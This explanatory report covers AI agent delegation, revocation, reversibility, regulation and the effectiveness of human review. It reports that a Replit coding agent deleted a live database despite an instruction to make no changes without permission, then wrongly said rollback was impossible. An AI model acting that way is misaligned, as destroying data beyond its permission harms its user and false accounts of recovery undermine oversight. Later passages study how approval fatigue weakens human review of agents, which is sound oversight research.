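When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, its permissions should shrink or stay the same. If *P₀* is what the household itself may do, *P₁* what it allows its agent to do, and *P₂* what that agent allows the next one to do, then

*P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …*

which means that each set contains the one after it. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing attenuation. Permission to appoint further agents has to be one of the permissions in the set, as agency law also requires. In practice authority tends to grow instead, because each delegator grants slightly more than the task needs to avoid trouble later. Some systems cannot hand on a narrower permission at all, so people share their passwords, and afterwards nobody can tell who did what.

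When an agent passes spending authority to helpers, the amounts it hands out plus what it spends itself must not exceed its own limit. Otherwise, an agent with a £400 limit could give £250 to each of two helpers.

The household is also not the only one whose consent matters. An action is in order only if it lies in the intersection

*A = U ∩ D ∩ S ∩ L*

where *U* is what the user permits, *D* what the deployer permits, *S* what the receiving site permits and *L* what the law permits.

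#### Booking a hotel room in three steps

Suppose the household wants to spend a night in Edinburgh and delegates the booking.

1. The household lets a trip agent spend up to £400 on train tickets and a refundable hotel room by Friday. The trip agent may use other agents.
2. The trip agent lets a hotel agent reserve one refundable room for up to £230 by Thursday, which leaves £170 for the train. The hotel agent may use a payment agent.
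3. The hotel agent finds a room for £210 and lets a payment agent pay that hotel once, within the next hour.

Each agent has less authority than the one before. During its search, the hotel agent came across several offers, and it had to check each against all four sets:

| Offer | User | Deployer | Site | Law | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable room, £210 by card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
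| Non-refundable room, £170 by card | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refundable room, £195 by bank transfer | Yes | No, cards only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refundable room, £205, on a site that bars agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The law might stop an addition to the booking, such as travel insurance, if the company behind the agent lacked the authorisation required to arrange it.

The intersection determines what the agents may do, but not necessarily what the household owes. If the hotel agent booked the non-refundable room by mistake, it would have exceeded its permission. The hotel might still be entitled to payment, because it had no way of knowing about the household's condition.

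#### Calling it off

Suppose the payment agent received its one-hour permission at 13:40 and the household cancels the trip at 14:00. Whether the agent can still pay depends partly on how the hotel's site checks permissions. If the site checks with the issuer each time, it will refuse a payment at 14:01. If the permission is a self-contained token, a signed piece of data that the site can check offline, the agent can keep using it until 14:40. Online checks take longer, so a company has to choose between speed and quick revocation. Bucci and Lu want systems to check authority at the moment of each action and to refuse the action if they cannot complete the check.

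A payment already under way at 14:00 poses a different problem. No technical design can fully prevent a revocation from coinciding with an action, so Bucci and Lu advise deciding in advance whether such actions may finish and how to record them.

When a permission is revoked or otherwise lapses, all later permissions in the chain should lapse too. Otherwise, if the household withdraws the trip agent's permission and the hotel agent holds a separate one that runs until Thursday, the hotel agent may book another room on Wednesday. The household cannot be expected to cancel each permission itself, because it may not know that the hotel agent exists.

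Withdrawing an agent's permission does not automatically end its apparent authority. A hotel with reason to believe the agent still acts for the household can generally rely on that belief until it learns otherwise, so the household should tell the hotel too. Once the hotel has confirmed the booking, it is too late to revoke permission, and the household has to cancel the room.

### What a credential can prove

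A hotel that receives a booking from software needs a way to check whom the software acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, to cover agents. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. The paper also suggests turning instructions in ordinary language into structured access rules that a person can inspect.

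This would help the hotel tell the household's agent apart from a program using a stolen password. It would also give the household evidence of the limits it had set. If the hotel had seen those limits, the evidence could defeat a claim of apparent authority.

Bucci and Lu point out that a credential may still permit a class of actions without recording their purpose or conditions. The token in the Edinburgh example might allow "hotel, refundable, up to £230" but omit that the household wants the room only if it can get train tickets. Two organisations may also read the same term differently. "Refundable" could mean cash back at one hotel and a voucher at another, and nobody would notice until the household cancelled.

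OAuth can already record a chain of agents and distinguish the person for whom an agent acts from the agent presenting the token. According to Bucci and Lu, however, the limits attached to each link still have no agreed meaning across systems. Bucci and Lu recommend logging both an action and the basis on which a system authorised it.

Even a perfect record of a delegation cannot establish that the delegator had the authority to delegate. The daughter who wants to sell her mother's car could sign a flawless delegation token, but the car would still belong to her mother.

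Bucci and Lu also hold that systems exercise authority only when they act, and that systems which analyse or recommend merely influence others. This distinction is convenient for engineers but too narrow for decisions about people, because it would exclude SCHUFA's credit scores, which the CJEU treated as decisions. In case C, a log of executed actions would include the refusal but could omit the recommendation that determined it.

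### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The table was based on the assumption that an agent must stay away from a site that bars it. The central issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is whether the law enforces that. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* to stop using or enabling Comet's agents in the store. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that its agent inherits users' permissions because it acts for them and they have granted it access to their accounts. In terms of the formula, Perplexity claimed that the user's consent also determines what the site permits.

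Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian statute. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet to make purchases on Amazon (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

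The deciding question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had gained access, using the assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

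In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result and held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook's servers.

The August ruling covers only "access" under the hacking statute on these facts. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper's permission therefore does not cancel the site's refusal. Amazon has lost one means of enforcing that refusal against Perplexity, at least for now, but it may have other means against its own customers.

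That could leave shoppers worse off in one respect, because if the assistant is only their tool, they break Amazon's terms when it shops there. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur legal liability if they had to research every site's conditions before visiting it. He accepts that site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

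The case is ongoing. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December a district judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

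The judge has not decided whether those claims are true. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers connect directly to its store, the reasoning that protected Perplexity in August would no longer apply. Two shoppers, one on a laptop and one on a phone, could then give the same assistant the same permission, but only the phone purchase would involve access by Perplexity.

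## What can be undone, by whom and at what cost

An agent can stay within its authority and still buy the wrong thing. How much that matters depends largely on reversibility, which comes down to four questions:

- Can anyone restore the former state?
- How much of the loss can the injured person recover?
- How long does the chance of reversal last?
- Who can start the reversal?

Suppose a household's agent orders a £60 coat in the wrong size. The household can return the coat for a refund, losing only £4 for postage. In the UK, it generally has 14 days after delivery to cancel an online order, and it needs nobody's permission. If the agent orders forty kilos of fresh fish, the household does not have this right to cancel, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly.

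### Rollback, compensation and appeal

People use "undo" to mean several things. Technical rollback returns a computer system to an earlier state, as when an administrator restores yesterday's copy of a file. Compensation leaves the original act in place and offsets it with another, such as a refund. A successful appeal changes the official outcome, for example from a refusal to an approval.

After a successful appeal, someone still has to pay any money owed and correct the data. If a tribunal finds that a benefits office wrongly stopped a claimant's payments in March, the office has to pay the arrears and tell the local council, which may have cut her housing support because of the mistake. The legal rights to contest automated decisions mostly give her a second decision, and whether she is paid and the records are corrected depends on what the office does afterwards.

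Rollback can restore a system's earlier state without undoing an action's effects outside that system. If an agent signs a contract by mistake, an engineer can delete every trace of it from the company's database, but that doesn't cancel the contract with the other party.

### Four things that are hard to undo

#### A loan granted too late

A mortgage lender's software refuses an applicant on 1 June because her credit file lists someone else's debt. She complains, and an underwriter finds the error. The lender approves the loan on 28 June, within the month UK law allows for a response, but the seller had already accepted another offer on 15 June.

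The lender's records now show an approved loan, as they should have from the start. The applicant has no house and has wasted £1,200 on a survey and a solicitor. The lender could refund the £1,200, but it cannot make the new buyer leave. It had only two weeks in which it could have fully undone the harm, and that deadline depended on a seller it had never dealt with. A rougher three-day review would have been more useful to the applicant than a thorough four-week one.

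#### A deleted database

Restoring a deleted database requires a backup, and the backup's age determines how much data is lost. If a shop's system makes a copy at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of data. At 40 orders an hour, that is 600 orders, which staff might partly reconstruct from emails and card payments. Only an administrator can start the restoration, and a customer whose order is missing from the backup has to persuade the shop that it existed.

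#### A sent message

If an agent emails an applicant's bank statements to the wrong address, the lender can ask the recipient to delete them, but cannot check that he did or make him forget what he read. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and the sender can cancel only during that time.

#### A payment

Some payments are easier to reverse than Singapore's framework suggests. A retailer can refund a card payment, and the card issuer can often reclaim the money if the goods never arrive. After a bank transfer to the wrong account, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient generally has to agree and may already have spent it. A household that lets its agent pay only by card therefore makes many of the agent's mistakes cheaper without restricting what it can buy.

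### How engineers make actions reversible

#### Backups and the Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. It would also offer a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code.

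The data was recoverable, but Lemkin nearly gave up on it because his information came from the system that had caused the damage. A user should be able to see which backups exist without asking the agent. The agent should also not have permission to delete them, or one mistake could destroy both the database and its backups.

Restoring a backup can erase valid data. If an agent corrupts ten of a shop's customer records on Monday and the shop restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, it also loses every order placed since that copy was made. The shop would do better to restore only those ten records, but it needs a log to identify them.

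#### Staged execution

Staged execution delays or limits the effects of an action so that someone can still stop it easily. A simple example is Gmail's option to hold a sent email for 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. An agent can also work on a copy of the data and show a person the differences before changing the original, or it can start with a small batch. A benefits office that plans to recalculate 50,000 claims could recalculate 50 and wait a month for complaints. That would reveal a fault that affects one claim in ten, but would probably miss a fault that affects one in a thousand.

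The delay is not free. Waiting a month postpones every correct recalculation too, including those that would raise a claimant's income.

#### Compensating transactions

Some tasks involve several organisations, so no single administrator can restore them all. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for long tasks in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a task into steps *T₁*, *T₂* and so on, and give each step a compensating action, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on. If the task fails after step *j*, the system carries out the compensating actions in reverse order:

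*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

An agent should generally leave the step it cannot undo until last. Suppose the room for the Edinburgh trip costs £210 and is refundable, while the train tickets cost £150 and are not. If the agent buys the tickets first and then finds no room, the household loses £150. If it reserves the room first and then finds no train, it can cancel the room and the household loses nothing.

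Compensation rarely restores everything exactly as it was. While the agent held the room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, who has since booked elsewhere. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the hotel's cancellation page is down until the refund deadline has passed.

#### Research on undo for agents

Developers have started to build these methods into agents. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting people check an agent's actions after seeing the results, because results are often easier to judge than code. This is safe only if the person can undo the action or the system has limited the possible damage beforehand, for example by giving the agent narrow permissions.

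*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tests a system that takes a snapshot of an agent's files before it runs a risky command and restores them if the command fails. In the experiments, the system intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back every failed state, adding about 1.8 seconds (14.5%) to each transaction. These results are encouraging, though they come from a prototype's own tests. The snapshots cover only files, so restoring them does not undo an email the command sent or a call it made to a bank's payment system.

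The ability to undo changes may also make agents more successful. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. If a repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system reverses it before trying another. On two sets of test problems, the system succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, but the comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of undo. The system's safety guarantee assumes that every change has a working undo command and that nobody else changes the service at the same time. Both assumptions are reasonable for a server under one company's control, but they would fail for a household's agent dealing with three shops and a bank.

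Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, wants every autonomous act to be explicitly authorised, continuously audited and reversible. He sets a design target of repairing faults in under a minute, among others, but reports no measurements. Taken literally, his principle would stop an agent from sending any email by itself. The principle is easier to apply to a company's internal systems, which are his main subject, than to an agent whose actions affect outsiders.

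### Canada's four levels

The methods above help engineers undo particular actions, while Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses reversibility to help determine how much human control a government system needs. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and is mandatory for federal departments. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI regulation.

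According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover private lenders or the Canada Revenue Agency. The Directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score, a summary or one decision in a series. A department therefore cannot avoid it by dividing up the work, as SCHUFA and its customers might have done. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the Directive may also cover AI agents.

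The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that a department must complete before launching a system. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover the data, the algorithm, the type of decision and its effects, including how long they last and how reversible they are. The score places the system at one of four levels, which determine the department's duties.

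| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | Human must make it | Human must make it |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
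| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal |
| Approval to operate | See below | See below | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The descriptions of typical effects come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as amended in April 2023. That version required no special approval at the two lower levels. The Secretariat's draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring an assistant deputy minister's approval at those levels. It still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, and it kept the scale of effects from brief and reversible to perpetual and irreversible. It also proposed that ways to challenge a decision be "timely, effective, and easy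 to access", which would help the applicant who had two weeks to save her house purchase.

Duration is a useful addition to reversibility because an effect can do harm until someone reverses it. A claimant who gets her benefits back after seven weeks may have missed two rent payments. But the descriptions of the levels pair effects that are harder to reverse with effects that last longer, and the two often don't go together. If border software wrongly sends a traveller for two hours of questioning, the effect is brief but irreversible. An official could easily correct a program that underpays a pension by $20 a month, yet the error might continue for nine years because nobody checks.

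The questionnaire handles such mixed cases better because it adds up points for separate answers, but reversibility counts for less as a result. An earlier version of the tool's web page, also from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. In the current version, these are two factors among many. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 of the 169 risk points, or 31%. A system with the worst possible impact score would still need about 35 points from other questions, such as those about sensitive data or a complex algorithm, to reach level III, which requires a human decision.

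Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never investigated how long a wrongful refusal affects people could therefore get a lower score than one that has.

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures may deduct 15% from a system's risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%) would apparently drop to 76.5 points (45%), and so from level III to level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Many of these measures are worthwhile, including consultations, audit trails and privacy assessments, but few make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

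### When to ask a person first

Canada sets the level of human involvement for a whole system. An agent that takes dozens of different actions a day also needs a way to decide which of them to check with someone beforehand. A simple rule compares the cost of asking with the loss that asking is likely to prevent. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake;
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake;
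- *L* is the loss if it goes ahead;
- *r* is the share of that loss that someone can recover;
- *c* is the cost of the reversal;
- *h* is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

A mistake costs *(1 − r) × L + c*, which is the part of the loss that nobody recovers plus the cost of recovering the rest. Without a check, the expected cost of the action is *p* times that amount. A reviewer prevents a share *d* of it, so the agent should ask when

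*p × d × [(1 − r) × L + c] > h*

Suppose one action in a hundred is a mistake (*p* = 0.01), the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes (*d* = 0.8), and asking costs £1. The agent wants to buy a £200 chair. If the chair is wrong, the household can recover 95% of the price, and returning it costs £5. The benefit of asking is 0.01 × 0.8 × (£10 + £5) = £0.12, which is less than the £1 cost, so the agent should buy the chair without asking. If the agent wants to pay a £20,000 deposit that nobody can recover, the benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × £20,000 = £160, and it should ask.

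The deposit costs a hundred times as much as the chair, but asking about it is worth over 1,300 times as much. With these numbers, the agent should ask about any irrecoverable payment above £125 and any purchase with the chair's return terms above £2,400. A single spending limit would be too strict for purchases like the chair or too loose for payments like the deposit.

The recoverable share also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. If the shop accepts returns for only 14 days and the household is away for a month, the household recovers nothing, and the benefit of asking about the chair rises from £0.12 to £1.60. On average, asking is worthwhile if the household would notice fewer than about 40% of such mistakes before the deadline.

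All the figures here are invented, and the rule is only an illustration. A developer may have a rough idea of *p* for groceries but none for an unfamiliar task, and how many mistakes reviewers catch has to be measured separately. The rule also requires a price for every loss, which is difficult to set for harms such as sending a private photograph to the wrong person.

More seriously, the rule leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose a lender's software is about to refuse an applicant, and an underwriter could read the file for £5. A wrongful refusal would cost the lender £400 in profit and the applicant £15,000. With the same values of *p* and *d*, and nothing recoverable, asking is worth £3.20 to the lender and £120 to the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses would skip the £5 check. In case B the household bears most of the losses itself, so its own calculation is a better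 guide, though it may still leave out the fishmonger's losses.

### How small errors become irreversible

The rule also treats each action separately, which is misleading when many errors have the same cause. If an agent wrongly charges one customer £4 and she never gets it back, a check would have been worth about 3p. If the same fault affects 50,000 customers, one check before any of them were charged would have been worth £1,600. For repeated decisions, the organisation should apply the rule to the whole batch.

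An error that is easy to reverse for one person can also be impossible to reverse in time when it affects many. Suppose a benefits office wrongly cuts 10,000 people's payments. An official can correct a claim in twenty minutes, and each person can manage for 13 weeks before falling behind on the rent. If the office can correct only 200 claims a week, it will need 50 weeks to correct them all. It will reach 2,600 people within the first 13 weeks, and the other 7,400 will fall behind. The office could correct the claims together if it can identify everyone affected from its records, but some faults require someone to examine each file.

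Errors can become harder to correct the longer they go unnoticed. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and an agent enters a wrong date of birth, by day 31 every remaining backup contains the mistake. Other organisations may also have copied the date, and correcting the original record won't correct their copies. Very small losses are especially likely to go uncorrected, because few customers will spend an hour on the phone to recover £4.

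The 2024 draft of Canada's Directive would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which a human overrode the system, and use these records to identify faults. Because complaints depend on people coming forward, an office could also contact a random sample of those affected to find errors that nobody had thought worth reporting.

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large the problem can become. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave annual totals. Where the government had no better information, its software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

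A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she had no job. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she had claimed too much. To disprove the debt, she would need payslips that might be several years old. After automation, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week, whereas officials had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year.

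In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of a class action over the scheme. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the outstanding debts. It also paid A$112 million under the settlement, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

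Robodebt's financial losses were largely reversible. The average person who paid lost just under A$2,000 and got it back. But the refunds and later compensation could not undo everything. Some people had waited years for the refund, and debt collectors had pursued some of them. A Royal Commission that reported in 2023 heard evidence of severe anxiety and depression, and two mothers told it about sons who had killed themselves after the government demanded money from them.

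Canada's Directive is better read as covering a similar scheme, because no law prescribed the averaging and it replaced an official's judgement about what people had earned. But a department could have described averaging as simple arithmetic and claimed an exemption, since the guide to the Directive excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set out in law.

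Individual appeals did little to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings. The government did not appeal against them, but it kept using the method on other people until November 2019.

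## Whether human review catches errors

The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's income averaging could examine one person's debt at a time and set it aside. Most people who check software output work much faster and see little beyond what the software shows them. The rules on automated decisions and the guidance on agents both rely heavily on such checks, so it matters how many errors they catch.

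### What a reviewer needs

A meaningful review requires five things of the reviewer:

- information about the case, including facts the system did not use;
- the competence to judge both the case and the system's output;
- enough time;
- the power to change the result;
- independence from the system's suggestion.

Suppose software recommends rejecting a job applicant because of a two-year gap in her CV. A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 cannot find out that she spent those years caring for her father. If he has her CV but doesn't know that the software penalises gaps, he may assume the low score reflects something more serious. Even if he understands the case, he may have only nine seconds to review it, or need a director's signature each time he overrules the software.

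Independence is harder to observe. A recruiter who sees the score of 41 first may read the CV as confirming it, even if nobody has pressured him. The employer could have him record his own opinion before the score appears, but then he has to assess the applicant from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found three recurring requirements in policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, none of which mentions time. Reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

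### How much time each decision gets

Suppose five reviewers must review 10,000 decisions in a day, and each works eight hours without a break. Together they have 144,000 seconds, or about 14 seconds per decision. That is enough time to check that the name on a letter matches the name on the file, but not to read a bank statement. The organisation would need 105 reviewers to spend five minutes on each decision.

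It can also send them fewer cases:

| Share of decisions reviewed | Cases a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 14 seconds |
| 20% | 2,000 | 72 seconds |
| 5% | 500 | 4.8 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 24 minutes |

Whether this helps depends on how well the organisation picks the cases. Say 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. Reviewers with 14 seconds per decision might catch one error in ten and correct 20. If the organisation instead selects the 500 riskiest cases, these might include 120 of the errors. Reviewers with almost five minutes per case might catch 70% of those and correct 84. But nobody would review the other 9,500 decisions, which would contain the remaining 80 errors and still count as solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

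Selecting only the cases in which the model is least certain misses those in which it is confidently wrong, such as an applicant whose credit file lists a stranger's debts. Reviewers could also examine a small random sample of the remaining cases. If they examined 50 of the 9,500 thoroughly each day, they would find an error every two or three days. That is about eight in a month of 20 working days, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors the selection misses.

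### Evidence on decisions about people

Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. He compared them with existing research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

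One reason is automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In one study Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they really were.

People also overrule algorithms for bad reasons. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect and abuse. So review can work in some settings, and his survey is better evidence against assuming that it works than against using it.

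#### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

In the first stage, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, to represent a loan. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one did not.

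Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, with help from the generic model, the fair model or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality.

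Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, in contrast to the usual automation bias, in which people defer too readily to software. The professionals still passed on the model's bias, so a company cannot prove that its reviewers are careful by showing that they often disagree with the software.

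The experiment was artificial, with only a few euros at stake and a short table of characteristics instead of a CV or an interview. Real recruiters might take more care, or less if they had hundreds of applications to review. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

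#### The ICO's report on recruitment

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. More than 30 employers volunteered evidence for it between March 2025 and January 2026, and most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions.

In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read all their answers. He has been trained to review every score. In practice, he studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button to reject them.

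The manager will never meet the red candidates, and so will never learn whether any of them would have been excellent, just as the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The volume of applications makes this behaviour understandable. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. Spending five minutes on each of the 9,900 unsuccessful applications would take one recruiter 825 hours, or more than 20 weeks.

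The ICO studied these employers' procedures, but it did not audit the employers or track what happened to candidates. It found that rejected candidates often get little human attention, but it did not establish how many of them deserved an interview.

Proving that a particular reviewer gave in to automation bias is harder still. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires a correct outcome to compare with the reviewer's decision. In hiring, the company that built the system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what a fair outcome is. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

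### Evidence on agents

People who supervise their own agent have more reason to pay attention than a recruiter does, because they usually suffer from its mistakes themselves. Most available data is about agents that write software.

In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

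This may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Users who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session.

#### An experiment with dangerous commands

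Anthropic released more data in August, when it replaced most approval requests with an automatic check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The 97% approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence of how well users review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless.

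The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

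The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

These results warrant caution because the testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic published them to justify a change to its product. A high catch rate is also less informative without the number of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of constant confirmations, but points out that the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

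Even so, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous, the experiment could measure whether reviewers caught them, which approval rates cannot show. An employer could test its recruiters the same way by adding invented applications with obvious scoring errors to the ones they review.

#### An independent study of code reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), who had no product to defend, analyzed 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

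In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' proposed changes did not get smaller, so easier work does not seem to explain the trend in their approval.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. But they did not directly measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Better code would also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers would have found fewer faults.

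#### What this means for asking a person first

Under the rule in the previous section, an agent should ask before making an irrecoverable payment above £125, assuming reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to about £735, and at 5% to £2,000.

These figures are only a rough guide, because a household would probably spot a wrong payment more easily than a tester spots a dangerous command. But they show that frequent approval requests can make human review less effective. A user who is asked about everything gets used to clicking "yes" and gives an important request no more attention than the others.

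Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people review better when they know something the agent doesn't. A user knows what she wants the program to do, but may not know what a particular command will delete. Some of the rejected plans were presumably fine but not to the user's taste, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors users caught.

### What each form of review can find

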